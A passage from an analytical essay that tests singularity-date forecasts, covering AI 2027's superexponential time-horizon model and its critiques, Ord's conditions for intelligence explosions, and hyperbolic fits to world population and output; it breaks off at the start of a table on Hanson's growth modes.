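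Looking for a peak is a useful check, and many more serious forecasts would benefit from it. But it is not enough, because a series can pass it without having a singularity. Suppose that something doubles every two and a half years, so that it goes from 1 to 2 to 4 in five years. This is ordinary exponential growth. Now take the hyperbola

y = 30/(10 − t) − 2

A hyperbola with a singularity in year 10 can stay within about 1% of an exponential for the first five years. Both equal 1 at the start, 2 after two and a half years and 4 after five. Anyone who fitted Pedersen's formula to the exponential series would find a clear best date about five years after the last observation, although an exponential has no singularity. This happens because the constant c lets the hyperbola shift down until its curvature matches that of the exponential. A clear best date shows only that the data curve upward.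 Evidence for a singularity would also require the hyperbola to fit better than the exponential, and Pedersen compared hyperbolas only with one another and with straight lines.

Pedersen jokingly concludes that machines are improving at a constant rate while human excitement about them accelerates. The constant rate is partly a product of the method. Pedersen fitted the logarithm of the output a dollar buys, and a straight line on a logarithmic scale means exponential growth. Test scores can't rise above 100%, so they couldn't have followed a hyperbola for long, however quickly the models improved.

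### Ten times the first doubling

In other forecasts, the formula itself produces the singularity. *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario, came with a model of when AI would be able to do AI researchers' coding work much faster and more cheaply than they can. This forecasting model used METR's series, but with the horizon at which an AI model succeeds 80% of the time. It gave about equal weight to an exponential curve and to one it called superexponential, in which each doubling took 10% less time than the one before.

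Doubling times that shrink in this way add up to T/(1 − 0.9), or ten times the first doubling time T, so the horizon becomes infinite after that long, whatever its starting value. With the model's central estimate of 4.5 months for the first doubling, that takes 45 months. After t months, the horizon is its starting value divided by (1 − t/45)^6.58. This is the same family of curves that von Foerster and colleagues used for population, with k = 6.58. They estimated k from data, whereas here it follows from the choice to make each doubling 10% shorter than the last.

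That choice controls the date. The table counts from April 2025, with a first doubling of 4.5 months.

| Each doubling is shorter by | Months until infinity | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | never |
| 5% | 90 | October 2032 |
| 10% | 45 | January 2029 |
| 15% | 30 | October 2027 |
| 20% | 22.5 | February 2027 |

The model drew its other main quantities at random from wide ranges to represent uncertainty, but the original version fixed the 10%. A chart accompanying the scenario used 15% instead.

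The forecasters used finite horizons as the sign of a superhuman coder. Nikola Jurkovic chose a month and a half, and Eli Lifland chose ten years. This disagreement is important if growth is exponential. Starting from 15 minutes, and counting only working hours, the horizon reaches the lower threshold after 45 months and the higher one after 73. On the superexponential curve, it takes 29 months and 37. That curve is so steep near the end that a threshold 80 times higher adds only eight months.

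The initial time horizon also has little effect on the date. A Reddit user ran the model with an initial horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, and the most likely arrival date for superhuman coders was still in 2026. In the simple curve, starting with a horizon 60 billion times shorter delays the month-and-a-half threshold by only 15 months. On these assumptions, the horizon becomes infinite in less than four years, however short it is at the start.

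A computational physicist who writes as titotal published this example in June 2025 in a long critique, which argues that the AI Futures Project's reasons for expecting acceleration did not support this curve. One reason was that moving from week-long tasks to year-long ones should be easier than moving from hour-long tasks to week-long ones, because it takes fewer new skills. titotal doubted this even for people, and doubted it more for AI, which learns from examples and has far fewer examples of long projects. The model also added a separate boost for AI that speeds up AI research. Run backwards, it implied that progress in 2025 was about 66% faster than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by 3% to 30%.

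titotal fitted two curves to METR's series, each with three adjustable constants, to show how little the data constrained the choice of curve. The two were almost indistinguishable over the years with data, but by 2030 one had reached infinity while the other gave a horizon of a few months. METR's series had only 11 points at the time, and the formula for the model's superexponential curve had at least six constants once it included research speed-ups.

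Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, thanked titotal, paid a $500 bounty for finding the mistakes and promised to correct them. They still considered superhuman coders by 2027 a serious possibility. They also said that their forecast was, unfortunately, the best in the world, and challenged others to do better. They first wrote that the critique would not significantly change their median date, then edited the reply to say that it might.

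Lifland and Kokotajlo disagreed with titotal more about the purpose of a forecast than about the curve. They wanted to turn their beliefs into numbers so that others could examine them, and they did this more openly than most forecasters. titotal objected that many readers took the numbers as evidence for the beliefs, and was right. Lifland and Kokotajlo chose a superexponential curve because they already believed AI progress would accelerate, so the curve could not be evidence that it would. Superhuman coders could still arrive in 2027 for reasons unrelated to the curve.

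How well the curve fits later evidence depends on what one measures. The curve put the 80% horizon at four hours by the end of 2025, as a commenter pointed out in the discussion that tdo (2025) started in *tdko's Shortform* that summer, when GPT-5 had just reached 25 minutes. The scenario fits even worse with the tasks AI does inside technology companies. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that the scenario's horizons are more than 100 times as long as those that OpenAI and Google report from their own work. But METR found that capabilities at Anthropic had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, puts this acceleration several months ahead of the *AI 2027* timeline. So far, the evidence supports the belief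 that AI would speed up AI research better than it supports the curve meant to represent it.

The project has revised its model twice. Lifland's mid-2025 update put a range around the 10%, moved his median for superhuman coders to 2030, and gave about a 90% chance that growth would become superexponential at some point. In December 2025, the project replaced the whole model with the AI Futures Model, which has a setting for how much easier or harder each doubling of the horizon becomes. When one reader set every doubling to be equally hard, the date at which AI automates coding moved to 2042. The new model is more careful, but this one assumption still moves its forecast by many years.

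### What "± 5.5 years" covers

The margin of 5.5 years in the 1960 paper depends on the law being right and on the 24 estimates scattering around the curve randomly and independently of one another. The usual way to calculate such a margin is to move the date away from its best value and see how quickly the fit gets worse. The faster it gets worse, the smaller the margin.

A small margin therefore means only that other dates fit badly on this curve, with these data and this way of weighing the misfits. Changing one population figure moved the date by nine years, and starting the fit in 1700 or ending it there moved it by eleven centuries. The 1960 calculation did not allow for either kind of change, and neither does Roodman's margin of 16 years either side of 2047 for world output. Even within one family of curves, a change in the exponent can offset a change in the date. Johansen and Sornette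 found decent fits to world population for 2030, 2040 and 2050 by letting the exponent rise from 0.88 to 1.14.

Forecasters can include some of this uncertainty by fitting several curves, giving each a probability and combining the results. But the exponential and the S-curve have no singularity date. If a forecaster gives them a combined probability of 10%, no range of years can have more than a 90% chance of containing the singularity.

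## Why the model must fail before its date

Even if exact population figures for every year since the time of Christ lay on the 1960 hyperbola, its date would still be wrong, because near the end the curve requires faster growth than any human population could achieve. Early critics of the equation pointed out that a pregnancy takes nine months. The curve's doubling time falls in a straight line to zero, so it must eventually become shorter than that.

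Women of childbearing age make up roughly a quarter of the world's population, so if each of them had a child every year and nobody died, population would grow by about 25% a year. The equation's growth rate, 0.99/τ, reaches this limit near the end of 2022, about four years before the singularity. By mid-May 2025, the equation doubles the population in nine months, which would require every female on Earth, of any age, to bear twins.

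So population could not have become infinite, but this limit applies too close to the predicted date to explain why the equation failed. The equation gives about 46 billion people at the end of 2022. Actual population fell below the curve almost thirty years earlier, when the equation implied growth of only 3% a year, a rate some countries have exceeded.

### Finitely many trips round a loop

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, by the philosopher Toby Ord, extends the objection from babies to any growth that feeds on itself. Ord is mainly interested in AI systems that help to build better AI systems. Each trip round such a feedback loop takes some time, which he calls the generation time, and at the end of the trip the system's capability rises by a finite amount. He proves that growth of this kind reaches infinity at a finite date if, and only if, it meets two conditions:

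- **Zeno condition:** the generation times shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them add up to a finite total.
- **Boundlessness condition:** capability would pass every finite level if the trips went on forever.

If only finitely many trips fit in before a date, capability on that date is the starting level plus finitely many finite gains, so it is finite. If infinitely many trips fit in but their gains add up to a limited total, capability never rises by more than that total. If infinitely many trips fit in and their gains add up without limit, capability passes every level by that date.

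Generation times can shrink towards zero without meeting the Zeno condition. Suppose the first generation of machines takes a year to design the next, the second works twice as fast as the first, and the third works three times as fast as the first. If this pattern continues, the generation times are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 … of a year. Their sum grows past every limit, so there is no singularity. If the speeds instead rise as 1, 4, 9, 16 …, the times add up to about 1.64 years, and a singularity is possible. Ord credits Moravec with noticing this difference.

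Exceeding one condition by a wide margin does not make up for failing the other, though growth without a singularity can be much faster for a very long time. Ord compares two systems. In the first, the generation times shrink as 1/n, where n is the number of the trip, and each trip multiplies the capability A by 2^A. In the second, they shrink very slightly faster, as 1/n^1.01, and each trip adds only 1/n to capability. Only the second system has a singularity. If the first trip takes a year in both, the second system reaches infinity after about 101 years. After 60 years it has gained only about 90 units, while the first system reaches numbers too long to write out within a few trips.

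Any minimum generation time breaks the Zeno condition, which requires infinitely many generations to fit into a finite time. If no generation can take less than a week, at most 52 fit into a year, and a finite number of generations cannot produce infinite growth. Such a minimum is an assumption about the world, but a very safe one, since even a signal inside a computer takes time to travel.

The table shows how a minimum time between changes affects the simple hyperbolic law, dN/dt = aN². Growth starts at 1% a year, which puts the singularity 100 years away. In the stepped version, N grows only once every 25 years, by 25 times the yearly gain the law gives at the start of the step.

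| Year | Size, continuous growth | Size, 25-year steps | Doubling time over the latest step (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | – |
| 25 | 1.33 | 1.25 | 78 |
| 50 | 2 | 1.64 | 64 |
| 75 | 4 | 2.31 | 50 |
| 100 | infinite | 3.65 | 38 |
| 125 | – | 6.99 | 27 |
| 150 | – | 19.2 | 17 |
| 175 | – | 111 | 10 |
| 200 | – | 3,202 | 5.2 |
| 225 | – | 2.6 million | 2.6 |
| 250 | – | 1.6 trillion | 1.3 |

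In the stepped version, growth still becomes explosive, but the population remains finite at year 100 and afterward. Ord considers this super-exponential growth without a singularity the normal result when growth accelerates and its feedback loop has a minimum length. Real births don't come in batches every 25 years, but Ord reaches the same conclusion for smooth growth whose speed depends on the population's size a fixed time earlier.

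The last column shows how extrapolating doubling times to zero can mislead. In year 100, a plot of the first four doubling times would give a nearly straight line that, if extended, hits zero around year 170. But the line then bends, and from year 200 on the doubling time roughly halves with every step without ever reaching zero. A doubling time that shrinks towards zero therefore shows only that growth is super-exponential. Whether a singularity is possible depends on the generation time, which may not be shrinking at all.

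### Computers that design computers

In Ord's example, computers design faster computers, and their speed doubles in two years, then one year, then half a year, and so on. The tenth doubling takes 34 hours and the twentieth takes two minutes. The example simplifies an argument in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985).

Now suppose nobody can design and build a new generation of computers in less than three months. The first four doublings go as planned, and after three years and nine months the computers are 16 times as fast. Every later doubling takes three months, so from then on speed grows 16-fold each year, which is ordinary exponential growth at a pace no industry has ever kept up.

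Ord thinks AI could follow a similar path. Progress would start as an exponential at the pace of human researchers. As AI took over more of the research, the loop would get shorter and growth would speed up. Once the loop could not get any shorter, growth would settle into a faster exponential, then level off as AI approached some limit of hardware, data or intelligence itself. Some loops take seconds, as when an AI system rewrites the software around it, but Ord doubts that these would get far while the system itself stayed the same. Training a new model takes months, and replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips could take decades.

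None of this makes the process safe. Ord points out that even if AI only made research ten times faster, with no further acceleration, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress.

Solomonoff's own model is more careful than the retelling. It tracks the size of the computer science community, c, which counts machines as well as people and starts at 1, and the computing power that a dollar buys, x, which also starts at 1. The community spends money on artificial researchers at a rate R, so

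dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = Ac

Cheaper computing buys more artificial researchers, and more researchers make computing cheaper at a faster rate. Solomonoff chose A so that a community of size 1 would double x every four years, as was then happening. Combining the two equations gives

dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

The squared term that produces the population singularity appears here too. The community becomes infinite after about 4½ years if R is 1, 11 years if R is 0.1, and 21½ years if R is 0.01.

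Solomonoff did not believe in the infinity. He wrote that infinities of this kind usually indicate "a breakdown of the validity of the equations", and claimed only that the community would grow at least 100-fold in the 11 years. In his equations, it reaches that size about six weeks before it becomes infinite, so the finite claim hardly changes the date. But by then the price of computing has to halve every two weeks. Solomonoff noted that earlier falls in price had needed radically new technologies, first vacuum tubes, then transistors, then integrated circuits. His equations leave no time to invent and manufacture the next one, and this omission undermines the forecast of hundredfold growth almost as much as it undermines the infinity.

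### Why measurements cannot show a singularity ahead

Even without a minimum generation time, accelerating growth need not lead to a singularity. A quantity that starts at 10 and squares itself every ten years grows to 100, then 10,000, then 100 million. Its doubling time halves every decade, but the quantity is finite on every date. Its growth rate is proportional to the logarithm of its size. Hyperbolic growth always has a singularity because its growth rate is proportional to a positive power of the size.

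The power law and the logarithmic law can be almost impossible to tell apart. Suppose something has a size of one million and grows at 1% a year, and a small increase in its size raises the growth rate by the same amount under either law. The power law then gives a singularity in about 1,380 years, and the logarithmic law gives none.

| Size compared with today | Growth rate, power law | Growth rate, logarithmic law |
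|---|---|---|
| 1 time | 1.000% | 1.000% |
| 2 times | 1.051% | 1.050% |
| 1,000 times | 1.65% | 1.50% |

After the quantity doubles, the two growth rates differ by about a thousandth of a percentage point, far less than the error in any estimate of world population or output. Even after thousandfold growth, the difference is modest.

The difficulty is more general than this example. If a quantity of size A grows at a rate f(A), it takes a time dA/f(A) to gain a small amount dA. The time it needs to reach infinity is the sum of all these small times:

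t0 − t = ∫ dA/f(A), from the present size to infinity

There is a singularity if this sum is finite. The sum includes every size from the present one upwards, but measurements exist only for sizes the quantity has already reached. Growth that has looked explosive so far could become tame later, or the reverse. According to Ord, local measurements can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion without strong assumptions about the form of the law.

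He gives an example with monthly growth rates of 10%, then 20%, then 30%. If the rate keeps rising by ten points a month, the quantity grows roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months, and stays finite at every date. Anyone used to the standard economic models would still take those three rates as a sign of hyperbolic growth.

Ord still treats a growth rate that rises with size as some evidence for an explosion. But he also wants to know how far and how fast the generation time can fall, and suggests that governments could require leading AI companies to report theirs. The proposal is sensible because people can investigate generation times directly. An engineer can explain why a training run takes three months and what would shorten it, but nobody can learn from more data on past growth how growth depends on size beyond the range observed so far.

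### Kapitza's human time scale

In the 1990s, the Russian physicist Sergei Kapitza repaired the population curve by building a human time scale into it. On the simple hyperbola N = K/τ, the world gains K/τ² people a year, which becomes infinite when τ, the time remaining, reaches zero. Kapitza added a constant to the denominator:

dN/dt = K/(τ² + h²)

Here h is 45 years, which he took as the human life span. A thousand years before t0, the new term lowers growth by only 0.2%, so the hyperbola still describes most of history. At 45 years before t0, it cuts growth in half. At t0 itself the yearly gain is K/h², its highest value, and afterwards it falls in the same way as it rose. The solution is

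N = (K/h) arccot(τ/h)

in which the arccotangent, an angle, rises from nearly zero in the distant past towards π in the distant future. Population therefore levels off at πK/h, exactly twice its size at t0.

Kapitza turned the singularity date into the midpoint of a transition. He put it at about 2000, when there were some 6 billion people, and expected population to level off at 10 to 12 billion. With a limit of 12 billion, his formula gives 8.0 billion people for 2026, within 4% of the actual figure. It is less accurate for the percentage growth rate, which it has peaking at 1.6% around 1981. The actual rate peaked at 2.1% in 1968.

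The forecast also depends heavily on h. With the other constants refitted, values of 25 and 45 years both give between 5.1 and 5.3 billion people for 1990, but population levels off at 25 billion when h is 25 years and at 13 billion when h is 45.

Kapitza's repair shows that a finite time scale can remove an infinity and barely change the fit to the past, but it is weaker as an explanation of why growth slows down. The length of a human life does not require growth to fall after t0. In the stepped example above, generations of 25 years removed the infinity, but growth kept accelerating. Growth falls in Kapitza's formula because he chose a formula in which it falls, guided by the countries where growth had already risen, peaked and declined. He believed that the slowdown came from the internal dynamics of population growth, not a shortage of resources. His formula is no test of this, because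 it contains neither resources nor births and deaths.

### When only the measure becomes infinite

Some quantities can reach infinity on a date because of how people define them. Engineers often describe a machine by its mean time between failures. Suppose a machine fails ten times in every thousand hours of work, and improvements remove one of those failures each year.

| Year | Failures per 1,000 hours | Mean time between failures | Hours without a failure |
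|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 hours | 99.0% |
| 5 | 5 | 200 hours | 99.5% |
| 9 | 1 | 1,000 hours | 99.9% |
| 10 | 0 | infinite | 100% |

The mean time between failures is 1,000/(10 − t) hours, where t is in years. This is the same hyperbola as in the population equation, and it becomes infinite in year ten, when the machine stops failing. Its reciprocal, the failure rate, can be zero, but the reciprocal of population, 1/N, could reach zero only if there were infinitely many people.

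A minimum generation time does not prevent this kind of infinity. The argument about loops assumes that each trip adds a finite amount to the measure, but here the last of ten yearly improvements takes the measure from 1,000 hours to infinity. No test of finite length could show that the machine never fails. If it runs for 3,000 hours without failing, engineers can be about 95% confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 hours.

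Ord compares such cases to the black hole that Karl Schwarzschild described in 1916. Schwarzschild's mathematics gave one infinity at the centre and another at the event horizon. Physicists took decades to establish that the infinity at the horizon came only from his coordinates, the numbers he used to label points in space and time. Choosing other coordinates removed it, but the infinity at the centre remained.

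Most changes of scale do not remove an infinity, which disappears only on a scale with a maximum, such as a percentage of correct answers. Chess players' Elo ratings, for example, measure the odds of winning on a logarithmic scale, and 400 extra points multiply the odds by ten. If a program gains 50 points a year, its rating grows linearly and its odds of winning grow exponentially, so people who disagree about whether its progress is exponential may only be using different scales. But if the odds went to infinity on some date, the rating would too.

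METR's time horizon, the length of task at which an AI model succeeds half the time, resembles the mean time between failures. If a model is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every hour of work, its horizon is about 0.69 times the average time between such mistakes. As these mistakes become rarer, the horizon lengthens, and if they stop, it becomes infinite. Ord concludes that an infinite horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of tasks METR uses. Strictly, an infinite horizon requires less than that, because a model that succeeded on 60% of tasks at every length would also have one.

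In either case, the model could still be worse than people at learning on the job, learning from few examples or having original ideas. Other AI systems could also be far more capable, solving harder problems or using much less computing power. Ord adds that a longer time horizon would probably not speed up the feedback loop much, because it measures how long a model can work, not how fast. A hyperbola could therefore correctly predict the date when time horizons become infinite, yet AI might do no more on that date than stop making mistakes on a certain type of computer task.

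### How much of the date survives

Models that end in a false infinity still have a reasonable defence. Ord writes that a hyperbola may fit for only a short time yet describe an enormous range of capabilities. If it describes that range better than equally simple curves do, it is a successful model, even though it fails at the end.

Under this defence, the date can even remain approximately right. On a simple hyperbola that reaches infinity in 50 years, a quantity grows tenfold by year 45, a hundredfold by year 49.5 and a thousandfold about 18 days before year 50. If the curve holds that far, people who disagree about how much growth counts as a transformation can still agree roughly on when it will come. Under exponential growth at the same initial rate of 2% a year, tenfold growth takes 115 years and hundredfold growth takes 230, so the predicted date depends heavily on the threshold.

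How closely the thresholds cluster near the date depends on the exponent k. The *AI 2027* curve has a k of 6.58. With the same 50 years remaining, it reaches tenfold growth in year 15, hundredfold in year 25 and thousandfold in year 32. Someone who expects such a curve to fail before its singularity has to specify which threshold they mean.

The length of the feedback loop is a bigger difficulty. Growth is fastest near the date, so the curve crosses thresholds in quicker succession there, and a minimum generation time has the most effect. On the simple hyperbola, the growth rate must reach 20% a year by the time the quantity has grown tenfold, and 200% a year by the time it has grown a hundredfold. The table shows the same law applied in steps of different lengths.

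| Growth process | Tenfold | Hundredfold | Thousandfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous hyperbola | year 45 | year 49.5 | year 49.95 |
| Steps of 3 months | year 45.75 | year 50.75 | year 51.5 |
| Steps of 25 years | year 100 | year 125 | year 150 |

With a three-month loop, the singularity date is an excellent guide. Growth never becomes infinite, but it passes the hundredfold mark within a year of the date and the thousandfold mark nine months later. With a 25-year loop, the date is far too early for all three thresholds. If the law is right, an approximate date is therefore much easier to defend for software that improves every few months than for human population.

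That condition is harder to meet, because close spacing between thresholds doesn't make the law hold. The population equation implied a tenfold increase from 1960 to early 2020, less than seven years before its singularity. World population fell below the curve before doubling.

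## What the date can signal: a change of regime

The 1960 population equation had to fail before its date, and that is useful to know in advance. Anyone who trusts such a curve as a description of past growth can conclude that the growth must change, and can put a latest date on the change. The argument has four steps:

1. The curve reflects a real mechanism, such as people having ideas that allow more people to live.
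2. If that mechanism kept working in the same way, the quantity would be infinite by t0.
3. The quantity cannot become infinite.
4. So the mechanism must weaken, or a different one must replace it, before t0.

The conclusion predicts a change of regime, that is, a change in the relation that governs growth. In 1960 it meant that the relation between the size of world population and its growth rate would have to change by late 2026.

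A limit on how fast world population can grow implies an earlier deadline for the change of regime. The equation's growth rate is 0.99/τ, where τ is the number of years left before the equation reaches infinity. If growth can never exceed 4% a year, it must depart from the equation by early 2002, or by late 1993 if the limit is 3%. The actual rate peaked at 2.1% in 1968.

A deadline of this kind is only as reliable as the fit used to calculate it. A fit to Yakovenko's data from before 1700 would have given a date eleven centuries later. A plague or a war that shrinks the population also postpones the deadline.

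The argument leaves the direction of the change open. Growth could slow down, stop or turn into collapse. It could also keep speeding up, as in the earlier example where a minimum generation time of 25 years removes the infinity. The change can be small, since a slight weakening of the feedback can remove a singularity, and it can come at any time before t0.

All growth ends eventually, but a hyperbola also gives a latest date for the change, and people who disagree about how many humans the Earth can hold will get nearly the same date from it. An exponential gives no latest date until someone adds a limit, and then the date depends heavily on the limit. Three billion people in 1960, growing at 2% a year, would reach one person per hundred square metres of land around 2270 and one person per square metre around 2500. On the 1960 equation, the same change of limit moves the date from about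 six weeks before the singularity to eleven hours before it.

### 2052, give or take ten years

Johansen and Sornette write that singularities are not present in reality but "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime". One of their examples is a coin spun on a table. Its motion gets faster and faster as it settles, and in the idealised equations it becomes infinitely fast at a definite moment. Friction takes over shortly before that moment and stops the coin, so the motion never becomes infinitely fast, but the calculated time is close to when it ends.

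They used UN population figures from year 0 to 1998, the economist Brad DeLong's estimates of world output for the same period, and several stock indices, including a version of the Dow Jones that goes back to 1790. A simple power law fitted to population gave the date 2078. They then added waves around the trend, each about 2.7 times shorter than the one before, because similar waves appear in materials about to break. This cut the typical error to about a quarter of its previous size, and the best fit gave 2056, although a second solution gave 2079.

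To check the date, Johansen and Sornette repeated the fit on eight versions of the population series, with points added or removed at either end. Seven versions gave dates between 2043 and 2062, which they reported as 2052 ± 10. The eighth, which stopped in 1970, gave 2034. The table shows the five versions that start in year 0 and end in different years.

| Last year of data | Fitted singularity date | Years still to go |
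|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 2034 | 64 |
| 1980 | 2043 | 63 |
| 1990 | 2043 | 53 |
| 1998 | 2056 | 58 |
| 1999 | 2062 | 63 |

Adding thirty years of data moved the predicted date of the singularity 28 years later, so it stayed about 60 years away, like Kelly's mirage. The formula with waves also has seven adjustable constants, and the longest data series had 19 points.

The abstract reports "the *same* critical time" for population and the economy, but the economic evidence is thin. For world output, Johansen and Sornette fixed the date in advance at 2040, 2050 and 2060, and found all three fits satisfactory. For the Dow Jones, five fits met their conditions, with dates of 2007, 2009, 2046, 2053 and 2067. They preferred the 2053 fit, although the typical error of the 2046 fit was larger by only about one part in ten thousand. The 2053 fit put the Dow at 36,000 to 40,000 in 2018–2020 and at 100,000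 in 2026. The index first passed 36,000 in late 2021 and is still far below 100,000.

By the time they wrote, population growth had been slowing for three decades. They took this as a sign that the transition had begun, with growth rounding off as friction rounds off the coin's motion. They dated the peak to 1970, about 80 years before the singularity. That gap is 4% of the 2,000 years they studied, but it is about a third of the time between 1800 and 2052, when most of the growth took place, and longer than most people's working lives. On these shorter scales, the singularity's date was a poor prediction of when growth would turn.

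They also describe what might follow. Humanity could enter a severe recession as the Earth's resources fail, with rich communities living in fortresses. Industry could adapt smoothly to ecological limits, or people could come to value knowledge and art over material wealth. Growth could also resume on other planets and lead to a new singularity centuries later.

A prediction that fits collapse, stability and renewed growth cannot be proved wrong. A forecaster can avoid this by naming the change in advance. Someone in 1960 who accepted the 3% ceiling could have predicted that the growth rate of world population would stop rising by 1994. That prediction would have come true, but a rate of 2.5% and still rising in 1994 would have refuted it. By 2001 it was too late for Johansen and Sornette to make the same prediction, but they could have said which of their scenarios they expected by 2052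 and how observers would recognise it.

### Milestones that run out in 2029

Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, applied the same reading to the history of life. The paper starts from two lists of evolutionary and historical milestones, the one by Modis that Kurzweil used and another by the Russian physicist Alexander Panov. Korotayev turned each gap between milestones into a rate, so that a gap of 100 years became 0.01 milestones a year, and then looked for the hyperbola that fitted these rates best. For Modis's list it was

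rate = 2.054/(2029 − t)

and for Panov's it was almost the same, with a date of 2027. Both curves accounted for about 99.9% of the variation.

Modis and Panov worked independently, with no sources in common, and their lists differ considerably. Korotayev, who had been sceptical of such lists, found the agreement between their curves striking. But both lists have the same problem as Kurzweil's chart. They include fewer events per century the further back they go, and any two lists made this way will give similar hyperbolas that end near the present, even if their sources are independent.

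The dates are sensitive to the choice of data and method. Panov's own calculation, from the same list, gave 2004. Another Russian researcher, Sergey Grinchenko, used a different series and got 1981. The last milestone on Modis's list is the Internet and the sequencing of the human genome, which he dates to 1995. Removing that milestone before fitting a simple hyperbola moves the date from about 2027 to about 2003.

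The mechanism is also doubtful. Korotayev reports a calculation by Alexey Fomin that population rose by a factor of about 2.8 between one milestone of human history and the next, while the time between milestones shortened by a similar factor. This would make sense if more people produce new ideas faster. But the same hyperbola also describes four billion years of evolution, and for nearly all of that time there were no people.

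Korotayev treats 2029 as a turning point after which the pace of change will slow, not as the date when progress explodes, and argues that the slowdown has already begun. His best evidence is that world population stopped following a hyperbola in the early 1970s. Kurzweil looked at the same milestones and expected enormous acceleration. The milestones end in 1995, so they cannot settle the disagreement, and the case for a slowdown depends on population and economic data that Korotayev brings in from elsewhere.

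### Innovations that reset the clock

*Growth, innovation, scaling, and the pace of life in cities* (Bettencourt, Lobo and colleagues, 2007) gives a different account, in which there are many changes of regime and each postpones the singularity. Bettencourt and colleagues found that wages, patents and crime rise roughly as a city's population to the power of 1.2. A city twice as large therefore has about 2.3 times as much of each, or 15% more per person.

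Wong and Bartlett (2022), in *Asymptotic burnout and homeostatic awakening*, set out the growth equation that follows. Resources rise as N^β, where N is population, and people use some of them to maintain the existing population and the rest to add to it:

dN/dt = aN^β − bN

If β is above 1 and the city produces more than it needs for maintenance, N reaches infinity at a finite date. Since resources are limited, the city would collapse first. Bettencourt and colleagues suggest that a major innovation can prevent this by changing the constants, which starts a new curve with a later singularity. But the new curve starts from a larger population, so the next innovation has to come sooner. The time available shrinks roughly as 1/N^(β−1). If β is 1.2, a city with ten times the population has about 63% as much time.

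Wong and Bartlett extend this to a whole civilisation, which the Internet may turn into one global city. They expect it to collapse when it needs innovations faster than it can produce them, unless it deliberately gives up growth first. They also state that, for β between 1 and 2, the intervals add up to infinity, so a civilisation that made every innovation in time could last forever.

That result holds if each cycle starts with, say, a million more people than the last. But if each cycle starts with ten times as many people as the last, and β is 1.2, the intervals might be 100 years, then 63, then 40, and so on, and all of them together add up to only 271 years. The series of innovations then has a singularity of its own, and the pattern of resetting the clock has to end by that date.

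Johansen and Sornette would reject the idea that innovation can reset growth, because they argue that new technology feeds the acceleration and so cannot prevent the singularity. The two accounts are compatible only if some innovations are part of the old regime and others start a new one. Neither account offers a way to tell them apart beforehand, so a defender of the theory can attribute any missed date to an innovation that nobody had noticed. The exponent of 1.2 comes from comparing cities of different sizes, which is weak evidence that one city, or the world, will follow the same law as it grows.

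### Why population growth turned in the 1960s

World population is a better test because its date came from a fit in 1960 and its growth clearly changed afterwards, 59 years before that date. Zaccone and Trachenko (2025), in *Global population crisis scenarios predicted by the most general dynamic model*, describe the change with a growth rate proportional to e^(KN), where N is the population relative to its size at the start of a period. If K is positive, growth speeds up as the population grows and reaches infinity at a finite date; if K is negative, growth slows down. They find that K changed from 0.072 to −0.032 around 1970, and that with the old value population could have become infinite as early as 2053.

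A change of sign clearly defines a regime change, and someone could have named it in advance. The new value of K is less convincing. It implies that the growth rate fell by about 4% as population rose from 3.7 billion in 1970 to today's 8.3 billion, but the rate has halved.

Scott Alexander's 2019 essay "1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled" attributes the turn to a break in the feedback loop between people and ideas. In the 20th century, people began to have fewer children than they could feed. Wealth still produced machines such as tractors, which replaced much human labour but could not invent anything. Alexander argues that growth in the world economy therefore stopped accelerating around 1960, and that AI able to do research could restore the loop.

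This account explains why a hyperbola in population might have produced a hyperbola in output, but it explains the timing less well. People born in 1970 would not have started work as researchers until the 1990s, so falling birth rates cannot have reduced the number of inventors in the 1960s. There are also nearly three times as many people now as in 1960. If technology improves in proportion to population, as Kremer assumes, it should be improving nearly three times as fast, even though population growth has slowed. Something else must have weakened the link between people and progress. Roodman cites evidence that returns to research have fallen over the past century, but adds that growth can still accelerate if the other inputs grow too.

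Alexander also mentions the difficulty of combining children with work and the cost of sending them to college. These may explain why some couples have small families, but they do less to explain a decline that took place in countries where few people went to college.

Downey's *The World Population Singularity* gives more weight to food and health. The Green Revolution, which brought high-yield crops to poorer countries, made food more plentiful and contributed to better public health, education and economic opportunity. More children survived, and parents who could expect their children to live chose to have fewer. Downey notes that population has grown roughly in a straight line since 1950. If it grows by 80 million a year, doubling from four billion takes 50 years and doubling from eight billion takes 100. The doubling time, which used to fall, now rises steadily.

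The Green Revolution came too late to start this. High-yield wheat and rice spread through Asia mainly from the mid-1960s, and the world's growth rate peaked in 1968. Families in richer countries had been getting smaller long before then. Roodman notes that population growth in the United States fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s.

Child survival explains more, because it can account for both the acceleration and the slowdown. When fewer children die, the population grows faster until parents adjust by having fewer, and then growth slows again. Demographers call this sequence the demographic transition. Worldwide, falling death rates had the larger effect in the decades before 1968, and falling birth rates did afterwards. This step is the strongest part of Downey's account, even though the Green Revolution can only have helped the transition along.

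Economists have also built the turn into models of long-run growth. In one by Ronald Lee, which Roodman describes, a larger population improves technology faster, but better technology slows population growth. In another, by Oded Galor and David Weil, changes in technology, education and family size together produce first an industrial revolution and then a fall in births. In both models, the progress that sped up growth also ended the acceleration. Lee's equations can also produce growth that keeps getting faster without reaching infinity at any date, so a similar feedback need not imply such a date.

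None of these explanations depends on how close the singularity was. Parents in 1968 were not running into a physical limit. Growth of 2.1% a year was far below the 25% or so that biology would allow, and there was plenty of space for more people. The regime-change argument reached a true conclusion about world population, but the impossibility of infinite growth did not cause the change. Birth rates would presumably have fallen in the same way if population had been growing exponentially, with no singularity ahead.

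### Changes of regime without a singularity

It is also possible to accept that growth has changed regime several times and deny that there was ever a hyperbola. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, treats economic history since two million BC as a few periods of exponential growth, each much faster than the last. In the version of the model that simply adds exponentials together, the main periods are these:

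| Mode of growth | Doubling time | Start of dominance |
|---|---|---|
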